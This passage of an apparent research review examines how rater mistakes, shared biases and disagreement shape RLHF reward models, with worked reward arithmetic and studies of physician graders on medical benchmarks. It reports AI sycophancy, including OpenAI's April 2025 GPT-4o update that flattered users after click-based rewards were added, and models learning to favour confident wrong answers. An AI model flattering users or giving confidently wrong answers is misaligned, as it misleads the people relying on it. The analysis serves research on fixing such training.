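In the remaining comparisons, the largest group in each dataset, the two answers agreed with the user equally. When the user had made a valid factual claim, so agreeing was right, the gap was above average in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, at more than 14 points. But raters in both datasets also preferred the more agreeable answer when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer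 to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of raters explain much of the difference. If so, developers can reduce this bias by changing how they collect the data.

### Newer models and better-qualified raters

The raters in the 2023 experiments were crowd workers judging models that are now old. Later studies used newer models and, in some cases, far more expert raters, but the raters still missed many errors.

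In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked 475 online workers to check sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. This was easier than rating whole answers, because each worker researched only one sentence at a time. The workers took a little over two minutes per sentence and were right 75.1% of the time, measured against labels from more careful human raters.

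Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and taking a majority vote of the five or so judgements on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%. If the workers' mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a vote of five would have reached about 90%. The shortfall suggests that many workers got the same sentences wrong. An AI system that searched the web for evidence scored 87.7% on the same sentences.

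Raters with medical training miss factual errors too. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers each rated an answer as a whole, then reviewed it section by section. The students and researchers also had to name at least one source. GPT-5 searched for errors separately. Where these judgements conflicted, a medical expert or a professional fact-checker decided whether there was an error.

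An individual first-pass rater caught only about 20% of the sections eventually labelled as wrong. When raters did mark an error, they were usually right (87% of the time according to the medical experts, and 75% according to the fact-checkers), so the main problem was the errors they missed. Some of the missed errors were serious. Before seeing anyone else's comments, the medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their judgements of the disputed sections.

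The 20% figure could be too high or too low. The experts and fact-checkers read comments arguing that a section was wrong, which may have persuaded them too easily. They also counted some faults, such as false citations, that the first-pass raters weren't told to look for. On the other hand, nobody reviewed most of the sections that both GPT-5 and the first-pass raters had judged correct, so the figure leaves out any errors in those unreviewed sections.

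The whole-answer ratings are closer to what a preference label records. Most longer answers that received the highest possible accuracy rating still had an error in at least one section.

Missed errors also distort the evaluation of automatic checkers. When Cecil and Freedman used only the labels on which all first-pass raters agreed, 2% of the errors that GPT-5 reported appeared to be real, compared with 90% when they used the reviewed labels. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated because GPT-5 had helped choose which sections were reviewed, but a developer relying on the 2% figure would have discarded a useful tool.

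Raters can miss errors even when they have the source text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reused human explanations of faithfulness errors from an earlier dataset and found that they often left errors out. The researchers had a model suggest additional possible errors, then reviewed the suggestions themselves.

In the hardest test of expertise, *DeepFact* gave PhD-level specialists AI-written research reports on questions they had chosen from their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, and had planted errors in 120 of them. The specialists judged 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly, even though they knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

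A rater who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the test claims were true, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the planted errors. Real reports contain a smaller share of errors than this test, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Still, the result suggests that better pay and qualifications are not enough by themselves to make raters catch factual errors.

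### Ways to help raters

Asking raters about errors first changes how they score an answer. Hosking and colleagues had crowd workers mark errors and then give an overall rating. These ratings were more closely related to nearly every type of error than ratings from people who hadn't seen the list of error types. Asking about errors first requires little more than a change to the form, but it can't help with an error the rater never finds. Hosking and colleagues also suggested using trained and well-paid raters, but didn't test this.

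OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, two early question-answering systems, supplied quotations with their answers so that raters could check claims with less searching. Raters still have to decide whether a quotation supports the claim, and a quotation can support a claim that the wider evidence contradicts.

Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of help from their AI fact-checker, focusing on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence in its verdict was low. On these, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so the study tested whether a weaker checker could still help a stronger one. Showing raters only the AI's search results and selected quotations improved their accuracy when its verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

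The best arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and gave the other sentences to human raters, along with quoted evidence. This reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when those raters worked without help. Once raters had improved with practice, however, the quotations no longer helped them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. A developer with experienced raters would therefore need to keep testing whether its AI assistant still helps them.

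*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not raise it significantly where the model was wrong. In those cases, people adopted the model's wrong answer more often than not.

Model-written critiques give raters more guidance than quotations because they point to a suspected error. Jain and colleagues describe the results for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques, as mixed: it did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the model alone.

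The *DeepFact* specialists gained much more from this kind of help. They first judged the claims alone, then saw an AI agent's verdict and reasoning wherever it disagreed with theirs, and changed their verdict only if the agent's case was stronger. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% in the first round and, with stronger agents, to 90.9% by the third. In the first round, the agent was right about 40 of the 56 claims they had got wrong, and they accepted 32 of those corrections. It was wrong about 23 claims they had got right, and they switched to the wrong verdict on only four of them.

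The specialists resisted bad advice better than the online workers, possibly because they had already reached and recorded their own verdicts. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. The specialists also returned to the same claims several times, so some of the improvement may come from more time with the material. In that round, the specialists corrected none of their verdicts on the 16 claims that both they and the first agent had judged wrongly.

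## How raters' disagreement and bias pass into the model

Random mistakes in labels mostly cancel out as a reward model trains on more labels, but an error that most raters share can become far more common in the language model's answers than it was among the raters.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose a question has one correct answer and one wrong one, and 90% of raters truly prefer the correct one. One label in five is reversed at random because raters misclick or lose concentration. The correct answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons, and under the Bradley-Terry formula its lead in reward shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. Given enough labels, random errors don't change which answer ranks higher as long as they reverse fewer than half of them.

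Noise makes the data more expensive because a developer has to collect more labels. When raters are almost evenly split between two answers and noise reverses a fifth of the labels, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many to tell which answer more raters prefer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a more general version of this result. They let each rater's opinion of an answer vary randomly around an average. The learned rewards still rank the answers by those averages if the variation is independent and follows the same pattern for every answer. Raters who overrate confident answers more than other answers break that condition.

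Suppose again that 60% of raters choose a confident wrong answer, this time because they can't check the facts, while the other 40% check and choose the correct one. The wrong answer's lead is ln(1.5), or about 0.41, less than half the lead that the correct answer kept in the noisy example. But a small β, which puts a weak penalty on moving away from the starting model, magnifies that lead. At β = 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of e^(ln(1.5)/0.1), or about 58. If the starting model gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, the trained model gives it about 94% of the time. At β = 1, the same labels would raise its share only to 27%.

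The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, that training reaches the best possible solution, and that the model has only these two answers to choose from. A real model can answer in many ways, so the odds between two answers could change 58-fold without either becoming common. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer who doubles every reward must double β to get the same result. A reward model also learns from many questions, and labels on other questions could strengthen or weaken its preference for confident answers.

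Collecting more judgements per comparison can make a shared bias worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of combining raters' preferences, reports that developers in many well-known projects keep only the majority verdict on each comparison. Majority voting works well against random noise. If each label has a 74% chance of favouring the correct answer, a majority of five favours it 89% of the time, close to the original 90%.

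In the biased example, however, a majority of five picks the wrong answer 68% of the time instead of 60%. The wrong answer's lead grows from 0.41 to 0.77, and at β = 0.1 its share of the trained model's answers rises from 94% to 99.8%. A developer could avoid this extra distortion by training on all five labels separately, though the original bias would remain.

### One score for groups that disagree

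Raters can also disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or understanding of the instructions. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it combines the raters' preferences in some way, even if the developer never chose how.

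Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this implicit rule is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer from the pool. The answer with the higher Borda count always receives the higher reward if raters compare random pairs, the labels are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score.

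With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote, but with three it may not. Suppose raters rank a confident wrong answer, a clear correct one and a muddled correct one. The 60% who don't check the answers rank them in that order, and the 40% who do check put the clear correct answer first and the wrong one last. The clear correct answer then wins the Borda count, even though most raters put the wrong one first.

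| Answer | Preferred to the confident wrong one | Preferred to the clear correct one | Preferred to the muddled correct one | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, wrong | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Clear, correct | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Muddled, correct | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The clear correct answer gets the highest reward, about 0.31 above the wrong one, even though most raters prefer the wrong one in a direct comparison. If the developer leaves the muddled answer out of the pool, the wrong answer scores 0.41 higher than the correct one. It also scores higher if the third answer is muddled and wrong, so that everyone ranks that answer last. The answers that a developer happens to sample can therefore determine whether the correct one gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem. A language model often produces many paraphrases of one answer, and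 the number of paraphrases can change the rewards of the other answers.

The Borda count uses the order of each rater's preferences but not their strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need the money.

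Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the answer one point less valuable to 80% of users and ten points more valuable to the other 20%. Including it would raise the average value by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the labels favour the answer without it, so that answer's reward is higher by ln(4) = 1.39. The difference in reward would be the same if the minority gained a thousand points each. Measuring precision wouldn't reveal the loss either, because every claim in the shorter answer could still be true.

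Better fitting can't solve this in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average value of each answer from such comparisons, however many it has. Collecting more comparisons from each rater might help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater instead of one are enough to identify the different groups. To use this method, a developer has to record which comparisons came from the same rater.

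Real reward models also fall short of the ideal in these proofs because they score every answer with the same parameters, so adjusting one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues prove that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. The proof doesn't show that this happens often.

### Who shapes the labels

The groups in these examples depend on whom a developer hires. Casper and colleagues collected figures from two early projects. About half of the raters OpenAI reported working with for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported hiring a group that was 68% white from an initial pool that was 82% white. These figures date from 2022 and may not describe current raters.

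Even when a question has one correct answer, such as when the Suez Canal opened, raters who don't have time to look it up rely on what they already know, which probably varies with their education, language and country.

OpenAI also selected raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against applicants but didn't rule them out. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Selecting for agreement removes careless applicants, but it can also remove people who know something the researchers don't.

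The raters who passed still disagreed fairly often, with Ouyang and colleagues reporting an agreement rate of 72.6%. Two different patterns would produce about this rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Raters might all choose the same answer when paying attention, but each depart from it at random 16% of the time. Or a fixed 16% of raters might hold the opposite view from the rest on every comparison. Averaging the labels would remove random mistakes in the first case, but it would outvote a consistent minority in the second.

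Written instructions affect the labels too. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and another on both halves. They tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The halves also came from different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

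The same paper also tests a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters applied different standards. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range lowered the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy at predicting which answers raters found helpful was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model trained on both halves. The same approach might flag answers that careful and hurried raters score differently, though the experiment didn't test factual errors.

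Developers can also use their customers as raters, and this contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

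The effect of a second signal depends on how much weight the developer gives it. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.8 lower on users' clicks. If clicks count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer leads by 0.1, but if they count equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.3.

OpenAI's routine evaluations had looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because, like the clicks, it measured what users liked.

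### Raters who contradict themselves

One way to tell random mistakes from settled disagreement is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated or very similar items in two public datasets. In one, PRISM, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings ("Hello", followed by an offer of help) 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version of it zero.

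Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels record no opinion, because people answer to complete the task even when they have no view. Others record a view that the rater formed on the spot and might not form again. In PluriHarms, such answers did not vary evenly around a stable average, as harmless noise would. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half.

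The paper's summary describes this figure as the change in the average rating after removing the inconsistent raters, but its detailed analysis describes it as the gap between the two halves. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by half the gap, about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" for 18.6% of requests. These verdicts came from simulated panels of only five raters, so a few changed votes can easily alter the result.

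Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by grouping requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied overall. A rater who carefully separated mild requests from severe ones within a theme would therefore look less consistent than one who gave them all the same high score, so the consistent raters were not necessarily better. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

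All of these judgements were about harm, which has no reference answer. For factual questions, a developer can compare labels with the truth. Consistency is a poor substitute, because a rater who always picks the more confident answer is perfectly consistent even when that answer is wrong. Repeated questions can still identify raters who answer at random, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5–8% of each rater's items would add 5–10% to the cost of labelling.

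### What a rater's judgement is for

Whether a developer should average out, preserve or overrule disagreement among raters depends on why the developer consulted them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the "extension" role, they apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the "evidence" role, they supply information about facts or about what a community thinks. In the "authority" role, they help to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public.

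| Role | What a label is | Whom to choose as raters | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A prediction of what the developer would choose | People who judge as the developer does | Some raters misread the developer |
| Evidence about facts | A report that something is true or false | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A survey response | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Views in the community differ |
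| Authority | A vote | A random, representative sample | The public needs a fair way to settle the matter |

Coyne says evidence should settle questions of factual accuracy, such as whether a model has stated the right dose of a drug. This seems right, because the correct dose doesn't depend on what the developer or a representative sample of the public prefers. InstructGPT's researchers, by contrast, used raters mainly to extend their own judgement, although they also told the raters to value truthfulness.

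The two aims are compatible if the developer wants raters to find the truth. But Coyne points out that the developer should then select raters for their ability to find it, rather than for their agreement with the developer. Some disagreement will remain even then, since physicians and lawyers often differ over answers in their own fields.

Majority voting can still mislead a developer who treats labels as evidence. Coyne considers majority voting defensible for factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict if each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. In the example where 60% of raters choose the confident wrong answer, each rater is right only 40% of the time, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong. The developer therefore has good reason to ask how raters reached their verdicts,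 and to give more weight to one who found a reliable source than to several who guessed.

Some questions involve more than one role. Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, but Coyne assigns the decision about answering to the public because it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A single preference label can't separate such issues because it combines accuracy, tone, offensiveness and everything else the rater noticed. Each of these may call for different raters.

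Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, with raters and instructions suited to each. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. But it would at least keep a rater's taste in style from being counted as a judgement about facts.

### Giving less weight to doubtful labels

If a developer could tell which labels reflect a bias, it could reduce their influence without hiring new raters. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to do this. A second language model, the judge, estimates how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as continuing a failing project because of the money already spent on it. Each comparison receives a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower when the estimate is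 higher. The method multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by this weight, so a label with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the reward model.

The weights have to differ between labels, because giving every comparison the same weight changes only the scale of the rewards and leaves their order the same. In the 60–40 example, the correct answer receives the higher reward once each biased label counts for less than two-thirds as much as each sound one. If biased labels outnumber sound ones by three to one, each biased label must count for less than a third as much as each sound one.

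A judge also makes mistakes. If it discards every label it suspects and is equally accurate on biased and sound ones, it has to be right more often than the raters are wrong for most of the remaining labels to be sound. In the three-to-one case, that means being right more than 75% of the time.

Horter and colleagues used multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 known biases. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on simulated rater labels, three out of four of which favoured the biased answer. Training with a fixed weight cut the model's share of correct answers from 42.4% to 1.8%, whereas training with the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%. The method still helped when biased labels outnumbered sound ones by five to one, with the model answering correctly 53.5% of the time.

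Success depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For 21 of the biases, the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, and the adjusted weights improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed weight. For four others, the judge's accuracy was below 55%, and the improvement was at most one point. These results fit the 75% threshold. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples per bias to find the bias types on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those.

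The judge's task in the experiment was unusually simple because every pair contained one correct answer and one biased one. A judge that could pick out the biased answer could have labelled the pair without any raters. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights, so it is unclear how much the simulated human labels contributed. In ordinary preference data, both answers may be wrong, and a rater may choose a confident answer that is also correct.

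Factual errors would be harder for the judge as well. It can often recognise faulty reasoning from the text alone, but it can recognise a wrong date only if it has learned the right one or looks it up. Horter and colleagues also tested their trained model on TruthfulQA, the public question set OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The trained model scored 0.5 percentage points lower than the untrained one, a difference that could be due to chance.

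## Physicians as raters: disagreement over medical answers

Physicians can recognise medical errors that general raters would miss, and developers pay them several times as much. But two physicians often grade the same answer differently. Most of the evidence comes from test sets, where physicians grade a model's answers but nobody trains the model on those grades.

The largest open test set of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its rubrics. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts part of it for Japan and explains its scoring. Each criterion in a rubric carries points, positive for something the answer should include and negative for an error or a risk to the patient. A grader decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total.

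Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 6 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 5 for a wrong dose. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but gives the wrong dose and doesn't ask about other symptoms scores (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27. If a second physician finds the ambulance advice too vague to count, the score drops to −5/15, or −0.33.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an agreement rate of 55% to 75% between physicians, and about the same between physicians and the automatic grader, GPT-4.1. OpenAI's researchers attribute the disagreement to unclear criteria and conversations, and to differences in physicians' specialties, risk tolerance and communication style. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much such sources contribute.

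### Where the disagreement comes from

They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. Each judgement records whether one answer met one criterion, and they call each answer-criterion pair a case. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

That implies agreement on 77.5% of cases, which is above the 55–75% range. The two figures probably use different measures. Borgohain and Mariathas also report agreement by theme as macro-F1, which counts the rarer verdict as heavily as the common one, and these scores range from 0.57 to 0.73. Raw agreement is higher partly because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is only about 0.36.

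Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance of the labels, a measure of how much they differ overall, into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of label variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% comes from some physicians being consistently stricter or more lenient than others. It corresponds to a typical difference of about 6.6 percentage points from the average, so a fairly strict physician would mark 69% of criteria as met and a fairly lenient one 82%. Seven physicians stood out from the rest, but removing their votes changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

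One strict physician has almost no effect on the average label in a panel this large, which eases the worry that individual trainers skew a model. Each physician supplied about 0.5% of the judgements, so one who is 6.6 points stricter than average moves the overall rate by less than 0.04 points. If that physician labelled everything, the training data would be the full 6.6 points stricter than average. Many medical projects have small panels, so this reassurance doesn't extend to them.

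A physician can also be strict about one criterion and lenient about another, so their average looks normal. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half. That suggests such habits account for roughly 8% of the variance, about three times as much as general strictness.

They interpret the remaining 81.8% as case-by-case judgement plus inconsistency. But their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers, which both physicians may have agreed on. For yes-or-no labels, the variance between two physicians on the same case is half their disagreement rate, which here is about 62% of the total variance. At least 20 points of the 81.8 must therefore come from differences between cases that physicians agreed on. Judgement of the particular case is still by far the largest source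 of disagreement.

Disagreement between physicians is also hard to predict. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how much physicians disagreed, and a model given a numerical summary of each case's text could not distinguish disputed cases from undisputed ones. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, though this is partly true by definition.

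Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations, covering 8,526 cases, by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases where the conversation had no uncertainty and 28.0% where it lacked context or had ambiguous wording, which makes the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. A comparison based on missing context alone gave a smaller increase, of 1.56 times. Where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

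The last result seems odd, since one would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. One possible explanation is that the criteria often concern how an answer handles uncertainty, and two physicians can agree that an answer admits the evidence is unclear even if they would treat the patient differently. The estimate is also imprecise enough to be consistent with odds of disagreement up to 25% higher. Missing information has a clear effect, but the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with more context.

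The data have other limits. Of the cases, 94% had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one against one, with no majority to show which physician is unusual. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate a settled difference of opinion from a grade that the same physician might reverse a week later. They cite an earlier study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of borderline breast biopsies only 53% of the time.

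### One patient, two kinds of disagreement

Emergency referral was one of the more disputed subjects in HealthBench, with physicians disagreeing on 25.8% of cases. For example, if someone tells a chatbot that their chest has felt tight since yesterday evening, one answer might tell them to go to an emergency department now, while another might tell them to see their own doctor tomorrow and call an ambulance if the tightness gets worse.

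The choice has a factual part, which is the chance that a patient like this has a dangerous condition. Records of past patients could settle that, at least in principle. It also requires a judgement about risk, because someone has to decide how large the chance must be to justify the trip. If missing an emergency is H times as bad as an unnecessary visit, sending the patient is the better choice when

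chance of an emergency > 1/(1 + H)

Three imaginary physicians might reason as follows:

| Physician | Estimated chance | H | Threshold | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 99 | 1% | Emergency department now |
| B | 3% | 19 | 5% | Own doctor tomorrow |
| C | 0.5% | 99 | 1% | Own doctor tomorrow |

If the true chance is 3%, C has made a factual mistake, while B has the facts right but accepts more risk than A does. B and C still give the same preference label, so a reward model fitted to all three labels gives the second answer a higher score. If C learned the correct figure, the majority would switch to the first answer, but B's label would stay the same.

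Missing context makes this worse. The message doesn't give the patient's age or medical history, so one physician may picture a 70-year-old with heart disease and another a healthy student. They would estimate very different chances, but might agree if they pictured the same patient. A developer could avoid some of this disagreement by adding a line about the patient, which costs much less than hiring more physicians.

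If the first answer also gives the wrong number for an ambulance, A may still prefer it because urgency matters more, and A's label then counts in favour of the wrong number too.

Hisada and colleagues give an example of how much such details can matter. They took a HealthBench conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and had Claude Opus 5.5 answer it in Japanese. The answer told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. It scored 0.84 under criteria that Japanese physicians had adapted, but 0.51 under directly translated criteria, which required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised the answer for not recommending aspirin.

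Rubrics separate the parts of a decision more than a preference label does. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test set, lists general criteria that guided the physicians who wrote its rubrics. One criterion is whether an answer recommends medical care with enough urgency, and another is whether it avoids alarmism about minor symptoms. But "enough" still depends on the grader's threshold. Physician A could mark the second answer as too relaxed while Physician B marked the first as alarmist. To separate facts from attitudes to risk, a developer would have to ask physicians to estimate the danger as well as give a recommendation. The developer could then check the estimates against evidence and choose the threshold openly, as a matter of policy.

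### Physicians in China, Germany and Japan

Physicians in other countries disagree too, although researchers have measured the disagreement differently in each. ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba had two groups of physicians grade the same answers from 11 models, which gave 82,500 pairs of judgements. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, who are still in specialist training, and the other had 45, who were more senior.

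Agreement between the groups varied by the model that wrote the answer, from a high macro-F1 of 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 to a low of 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. Cases with low agreement often involved answers that sounded broadly reasonable but left important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which patients should avoid a drug. One physician may give credit for an implied warning that another wants stated explicitly, even if they agree on the medical content.

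An answer can fail a criterion without being wrong. Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 cases, and an independent group found that these met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. The criteria reward completeness, and a busy doctor may leave out much that is true and useful.

The German test set, MedQADE, comes closer to testing plain facts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took questions with one blank to fill in from flashcards that medical students use. Ten physicians marked short answers from five models as correct or incorrect, using the flashcard's answer for guidance. On the 200 questions that all ten graded, pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.612.

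So even with a one-line answer and a reference beside it, two physicians gave different verdicts about one time in six. Some answers were probably hard to classify because they were correct but vague. The instructions told physicians to reject "fat-soluble vitamins" as the answer to which vitamin matters for blood clotting, since only vitamin K is right, but some other vague answers are harder to judge. The physicians agreed far less about how difficult the questions were (an alpha of 0.208, where 1 is perfect agreement).

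They could also decline to grade an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Preference labeling usually doesn't include this option, so a physician who can't judge either answer may have to guess.

For the Japanese test set, Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their 1,022 criteria. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 judgements they both made. The adaptation also exposed disagreement among the physicians who had written the original rubrics. One rubric both awarded 7 points and took away 10 for stopping the same medication. More than a third of the problems the team corrected were faults in the original rubrics, unrelated to translation or national differences.

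| Source | What physicians judged | Agreement between physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | HealthBench criteria shared by many conversations | 77.5% of cases, kappa about 0.36 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 criteria for each Chinese case | Macro-F1 of 0.71 to 0.84 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Short German answers, correct or incorrect | 84.1% per pair, kappa 0.61 |
| Hisada and colleagues | HealthBench criteria adapted for Japan | 75.6% of judgements, kappa 0.51 |

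These figures can't be used to rank the countries, because the tasks and measures differ. HealthBench and its Japanese adaptation have nearly the same raw agreement but quite different kappas, because the verdicts in Japan were more evenly divided, so chance alone would produce less agreement there. The German physicians probably agreed most because their task was the simplest.

### Models trained on clinicians' judgements

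Several projects have used clinicians' preferences as training data. For *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), three internal medicine physicians picked the best and worst of three draft notes, judging them on correctness, format and readiness for clinical use. The model then went through two rounds of DPO, with the physicians judging new drafts each time. *MedGo* (2024) also used DPO to train a Chinese medical model, with data based on doctors' feedback. *MentalHospital* (2026) used psychiatric clinicians' comparisons of candidate evaluations to train a model that grades other models.

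Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, measured how two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, performed before and after such training. They trained each model first on example answers and then with DPO. One task was to sort patients' messages by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. A single physician, one of the researchers, had labelled the messages.

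| Task and measure | Model | Untrained | After example answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency of message (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Urgency of message (F1) | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Exam questions (% correct) | Llama 3 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Exam questions (% correct) | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% |

DPO clearly improved Llama 3's sorting of messages by urgency, while Mistral's small decline could be chance. Both models also got better at choosing who should reply. However, the same physician labelled both the training and test messages, so a higher score means closer agreement with that physician. A model that had learned the physician's personal threshold for urgency would score well even if that threshold was poor. Savage and colleagues also left out ambiguous messages, on which a second physician would be most likely to disagree.

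The exam results are better evidence of accuracy, but they don't come from physicians' preferences. The preferred answer in each pair was the official one, and the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random. Two physicians graded the models' answers against the official ones, which left them little to judge, and they agreed 97.2% of the time, far more often than in any of the test sets above.

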